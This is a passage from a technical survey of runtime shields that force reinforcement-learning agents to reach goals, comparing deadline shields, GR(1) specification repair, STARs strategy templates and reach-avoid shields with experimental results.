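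The liveness pair is slightly weaker than the definition, because it applies only when the system satisfies every listed property. Suppose the arbiter keeps granting resource 1 but at some point stops granting resource 2. The pair then imposes no requirement, so the shield may remove every remaining grant of resource 1. A separate Streett pair for each property would prevent this.

An arbiter that never grants anything stays idle under such a shield. A recurring deadline on each grant would force it to act, provided the deadline is realizable, but it would also interfere with a correct arbiter that occasionally takes k+1 steps. Könighofer and colleagues report no experiments with liveness-preserving shields, so they don't measure how much more computation the larger game needs.

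The idea also suits circuits better than robots. The arbiter's liveness properties are about its outputs, which the shield can read before it corrects them. But a robot's goal is about its position, and once the shield replaces a single move, the robot continues from a different place, so nobody can observe whether it would have reached the dock otherwise.

### Keeping goals achievable and repairing the specification

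The shield by Georgescu and colleagues keeps recurring goals achievable without enforcing them. They write specifications in GR(1), a fragment of linear temporal logic. Under such a specification, if the environment keeps certain safety rules and does certain things infinitely often, the agent must keep its own safety rules and reach its own goals infinitely often. Synthesis takes time polynomial in the size of the game.

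When their monitor detects a violated assumption, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the agent can still satisfy all its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the tool computes a strategy with which the environment forces a failure, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees until they are realizable.
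4. The tool computes a new winning region, and the agent continues under the new shield.

One of the two test cases is a mine pump. The pump must run at the step after high water appears and must be off at the step after methane appears. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In deployment they do, and then no action satisfies both rules. The repair keeps the methane rule and requires pumping after high water only when there is no methane.

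The agents learned with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and paid for switching the pump, for electricity at varying prices and for high water. These are the results in deployment, where a reward closer to zero is better:

| Controller | Average reward | Episodes that satisfied the repaired rules | Actions overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0 per cent | |
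| DQN with the original shield | −747 | 0 per cent | 40 per cent |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Learner with a cost limit instead of a shield | −780 | 1 per cent | |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100 per cent | |

Reward was only slightly lower with the adaptive shield than with the original one, while the fixed controller, which cannot learn when electricity is cheap, did much worse.

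These rules prescribe the pump's setting at the next step, so any progress they enforce comes from a one-step deadline. Georgescu and colleagues also add a goal without a deadline, that high water must always clear eventually. Methane could keep the pump off forever, so this goal is unrealizable until they assume that two consecutive steps without methane occur infinitely often. The one-step rule is then enough to meet the goal, because it keeps the pump on long enough during a methane-free window to clear the water, and the agent cannot postpone pumping.

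Since no finite observation can refute this assumption, the monitor can only warn when no such window has occurred for a long time. In the simulation, methane clears with probability 1/4 at each step, so about 0.3 per cent of methane episodes last more than 20 steps. No strict deadline for clearing the water is realizable there, although a probabilistic one would be.

The other test case is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. In the model, a full tank holds 64 units and loses one per step under water. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step and can dive to 92, so a trip to the bottom and back takes 46 steps. In the test version, oxygen drains twice as fast once it has fallen to 48, so a full tank lasts only 40 steps, too few for that trip. In the repair that Georgescu and colleagues show, the program corrects the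 oxygen assumption, finds the specification unrealizable, and deletes two of the diver goals.

In the test version, the submarine never ran out of oxygen with the adaptive shield but always did with the shield from the original specification. The average score was 59 with the adaptive shield and 76 with a shield that had the repaired specification from the start. Two learners with cost limits also avoided running out of oxygen, but they scored only 20 and 22.

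The success rate in these tests covers only the oxygen rule, because the shield cannot enforce the diver goals. A submarine that rescued nobody could still have a perfect success rate. The shield enforces surfacing because the oxygen supply sets a deadline for it, but nothing limits how long the submarine may take to reach a diver.

### Pushing the agent with strategy templates

Anand and colleagues enforce "eventually" itself. Their shields, called STARs, rest on strategy templates, which Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, introduced as a compact description of infinitely many winning strategies. A template attaches three kinds of condition to the agent's actions in particular states:

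- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a co-live action only finitely often.
- If it visits the states of a live group infinitely often, it must also take some action of that group infinitely often.

In the 2023 paper's example, the agent in state a can move to b, c or d and must visit c or d infinitely often. From b, the opponent can send it back to a. The live group therefore contains the moves from a to c and from a to d. The agent may go to b any number of times, as long as it makes one of the other two moves infinitely often. If the move to d becomes unavailable, the move to c still satisfies the template, so there is no need to solve the game again.

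The algorithm finds live groups by working backwards from the goal, much as ranks are computed. Each round adds the states from which the agent can force its way into the set found so far, and the actions that do so form a new live group. Unlike a rank, a live group identifies only which actions bring the agent closer to the goal, not how many steps it needs.

At runtime, the shield adjusts the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions. Let μ(a) be the policy's probability for action a, and let γ be the enforcement parameter, which sets how hard the shield pushes. The shield computes a weight for each action:

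- An unsafe action gets weight 0.
- An action in a live group gets μ(a) + γ·c, where c counts the visits to the group's states since the agent last took an action from the group.
- A co-live action gets μ(a) − γ·d, where d counts how often the agent has taken it.
- Any other action keeps the weight μ(a).

The shield sets negative weights to 0 and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and scales again.

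Suppose an agent may wait or go, and its policy gives going a 1 per cent chance at each step. With γ = 0.1, the weight of going rises by 0.1 after every wait, so the chance that the agent is still waiting after 10 steps is 2.7 per cent. After 1,970 waits, the probability of another wait falls to the threshold, θ = 0.005, so the shield removes waiting and the agent must go.

In this model, STARs therefore impose a deadline of 1,971 steps. The designer never chose this number, which follows from γ, θ and the policy. With γ = 1, the deadline would be 198 steps. A deadline shield with k = 11 guarantees arrival much earlier, but it doesn't intervene until the agent has waited 10 times, whereas STARs begin to push the agent after the first wait.

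STARs also work where no deadline is realizable. If the designer computes the template against a worst-case environment, every run reaches the goal. The designer can also model the environment as random, and the guarantee then holds with probability 1. This second option handles the door that opens at random, and the designer needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities.

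Another theorem limits how much the shield interferes. For any history length and any tolerance ε, γ and θ can be chosen so that the shield lowers the probability of each history of that length by less than ε, provided the agent can still satisfy the specification from it. This includes a history in which the agent only waits, so with those settings a long wait remains almost as likely as it was without the shield. Anand and colleagues use the theorem to show that the agent can keep almost all of its discounted reward, because the shield can have little effect until discounting has made the remaining rewards very small.

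If early progress matters, γ has to be larger. For worst-case templates, Anand and colleagues prove that suitable settings achieve any long-run frequency of goal visits up to one visit per |Q| steps, where |Q| is the number of states. Unlike a recurring deadline, this frequency is an average and does not limit individual gaps between visits.

They measured the trade-off in FactoryBot, a set of 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. A robot had learned to maximize average reward without regard to a goal region, which the shield then required it to visit infinitely often. Over 100,000 steps on each grid, a larger γ brought more visits and less reward. The trade-off was steeper on grids where the goal region was far from the rewards. At a similar reward, STARs produced far more visits than adding randomness to the policy, because random moves send the robot in all directions, not just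 toward the goal.

Shield synthesis took up to about an hour for versions of the cooking game Overcooked with 68,000 to 2.2 million states, and it has to run only once, before deployment.

A third experiment used a simulated lunar lander whose policy had learned to land safely but not on a particular pad. The shield used a 60-by-60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell, which is far from its real dynamics. Over 200 random starts, the lander reached the pad 87 per cent of the time with STARs, 31 per cent with a safety shield that only forbade leaving the area or landing off the pad, and 10.5 per cent without a shield. Because the grid ignores the lander's speed and angle, the formal guarantee does not apply to this experiment.

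### Relying on the agent's exploration

The reach-avoid shields of Carr and colleagues keep the goal reachable for an agent that sees only part of the state, and they rely on a fair policy to reach it. The shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of states the agent could be in given its actions and observations so far. It allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is still winning.

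How much this helps an agent to arrive depends on how many ways of wasting time the shield still allows. In the Obstacle environment, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. In Evade, where the agent has to reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot, the shield often blocks nothing. Random agents reached the exit in about 1 per cent of episodes without a shield and 8 per cent with one. The theorem that a fair agent arrives with probability 1 was of little use in most episodes, because they ended after at most 100 steps.

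Carr and colleagues also tested whether an agent keeps its good habits without the shield. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, they either switched the shield off at once or faded it out gradually. The table gives their counts of violations, averaged over six environments:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
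| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

Fading out the shield preserved most of the safe behaviour but not the guarantee. The same would apply to an agent that had learned to meet its deadlines under a deadline shield.

Reach-avoid shields need a more exact model than deadline shields do. A shield that only avoids bad states can use a model with transitions that the real environment lacks. Carr and colleagues require the model to have exactly the real transitions when the shield must preserve reaching a goal with probability 1, because an extra transition might be the agent's only way out of a room. A deadline shield computed against the worst case can use a model with extra transitions, because they can only raise ranks.

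Tracking belief supports takes a lot of computation, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* divides the model into parts and gives each part a local goal, such as moving to a neighbouring part closer to the final goal. For an Obstacle model with 257 states, this cut synthesis time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. With 401 states, synthesis timed out on the undivided model but took 1,605 seconds on the divided one. The agent still has no upper limit on its number of steps.

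Carr and colleagues mention in a footnote that such shields can also be computed for a limited number of steps, and that these do guarantee arrival in finite time. A shield of this kind would be a deadline shield that ranks belief supports instead of single states.

### Showing the learner how much time is left

In the corridor, the robot's allowed actions in the same cell changed with the time left. An agent that cannot observe the countdown may learn a worse policy than necessary, even though the shield still makes it arrive on time.

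Suppose an agent in a workshop must reach the exit within k = 11 steps. Each step of work earns 1. Saving the results takes one step and earns 5, but afterwards the agent can only leave. Leaving takes one step and earns nothing. The best plan is to work for nine steps, save and leave, which earns 14.

An agent that cannot observe the countdown sees the same situation before every step of work. A policy of saving earns 5 immediately, while a policy of working earns 10 over the ten steps before the shield makes the agent leave. Choosing between the two at random does not raise the average above 10. The agent also cannot learn from the list of allowed actions when to save, because the list is the same from 11 steps left down to 2 and changes only when one step remains, which is too late.

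The remedy is to add the countdown to the agent's observation. Steps remaining are a better input than steps elapsed because they mean the same thing for every deadline. Training with k = 12 therefore covers every situation that can arise with k = 8 from the same starting states, as long as it includes low countdowns. An agent that always reaches the goal quickly rarely sees low countdowns, so some training episodes should start with little time left. If several requests have their own timers, the observation should include all of them.

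The papers on these four alternatives do not test a countdown as an input, but Carr and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They gave some of their agents the belief support, the information their shield uses to decide what to allow. In Obstacle, shielded agents without it needed roughly 2,000 episodes before they began to do well, while agents with it learned quickly. The extra input did not help every algorithm. Two of the five struggled to find the best policy even with the shield, possibly because they had too little data to learn to use the belief support. A countdown is a single number and should be easier to learn from, but it multiplies the number of situations by k+1 for an agent that learns a separate value for each.

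An agent trained with a countdown also needs one in deployment. A policy trained without a countdown still meets the deadline under a post-posed shield, but it may lose reward, as in the workshop. STARs have the same limitation because the policy cannot observe their counters.

### When an error makes the deadline unreachable

If the environment does something the model excludes, the rank may exceed the number of steps left. This happened when the person in the corridor blocked the robot twice in a row in cell 3, leaving it with 4 steps but a rank of 5. The shield detects this immediately, which can be well before the deadline. An operator alerted at that point has 4 steps to clear the corridor or make other arrangements.

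The design should specify what the shield does when no action is allowed. Otherwise, the shield can fail in deployment, as the original shield did in the mine pump experiment. That shield let any action through when none was allowed, and it satisfied the rules in every training episode but in no deployment episode.

A shield should keep enforcing the ordinary safety rules even if the deadline is lost. This is easy to get wrong because the product game treats a missed deadline and a crash as the same kind of forbidden state, so once the deadline is lost, every action counts as equally bad, including those that lead to a crash. A designer can avoid this by computing W, the winning region for the ordinary safety rules, separately and continuing to enforce it.

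The fallback of allowing only the actions with the lowest worst-case rank makes sense if reaching the goal late is still useful. Otherwise, the agent should switch to another goal. For example, a drone that can no longer deliver a blood sample in time should save its battery and fly home.

The model may also need correcting. Under the old model, the robot with 4 steps left and a rank of 5 would be at most one step late. But the person has just shown that two blocks in a row are possible. If the corrected model allows two but not three, the next move must succeed, and each of the two cells after that can take up to three steps. The rank is then 7, so the robot may be 3 steps late.

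Georgescu and colleagues correct assumptions first and weaken goals only if they have to, and the same order makes sense here. Their repair deleted two diver goals outright, but a designer can weaken a deadline gradually, since a shield with a corrected rank table can extend it by exactly the number of steps required. An extension helps when the only problem is lateness. It would not have saved the diver goals, because the oxygen would still have run out.

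Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent during a repair and warn that their procedure can be slow for large specifications. Under a deadline, the countdown continues during the pause. For a single goal, recomputing the ranks is usually fast enough. Otherwise, the agent can follow the old ranks until the new ones are ready.

For a recurring goal, one missed deadline should not end enforcement. The shield can restart the countdown when the agent finally arrives, so the next visit also has a deadline.

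### Deciding whether a deadline is adequate

None of the experiments with STARs, GR(1) repair or reach-avoid shields included a deadline shield, so the choice must be based on the properties of the task, four of which matter most.

A deadline is the right requirement if arriving late counts as failure. If a robot must leave a room before a fire door closes, a guarantee that it will leave eventually doesn't help. Any run the shield blocks for being too slow would have failed anyway. If the user doesn't care when the robot arrives, the deadline k is artificial and the shield may block good behaviour. A very long deadline can still be useful then, because it rules out an agent that never moves.

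If the agent's policy already makes progress and the only danger is that the shield's corrections might undo it, a liveness-preserving shield is enough, and the agent doesn't need to be forced to make progress. During training, constant exploration may also make forcing unnecessary, provided that episodes are long enough for exploration to succeed.

A deadline can handle worst-case delays only if some deadline is realizable and the smallest one fits within the time the application allows. The mine example fails this test because nothing limits how long the methane can last. If the delays are random and the designer knows their probabilities well, the designer can use a deadline with a small tolerance for lateness. If the designer knows only which outcomes are possible, STARs can still guarantee arrival with probability 1.

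Slack is the deadline minus the worst-case trip time, and it is all the time the agent has for anything else. If there is almost none, the shield determines nearly every move, and a fastest-route planner would do the same job without learning. With plenty of slack, an agent that earns reward by delaying will use it up, and the shield will take over late.

A designer can reduce late takeovers by combining the two methods. The deadline shield removes the actions that could make the agent late, and STARs shift the probabilities of the remaining actions toward the goal. Most runs then reach the goal with time to spare, and the deadline shield makes the few others arrive on time. Since γ can change at runtime, the designer can also strengthen the shift toward the goal as the spare time shrinks.

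Ranks are only as accurate as the model's estimate of how long things take. In the lunar lander example, no two cells on the 60-by-60 grid are more than 118 moves apart, but the lander took 4,650 steps on average to reach the pad with STARs. A deadline based on the grid would have expired long before a typical landing. The grid was still good enough for STARs because they needed only the direction of the pad.
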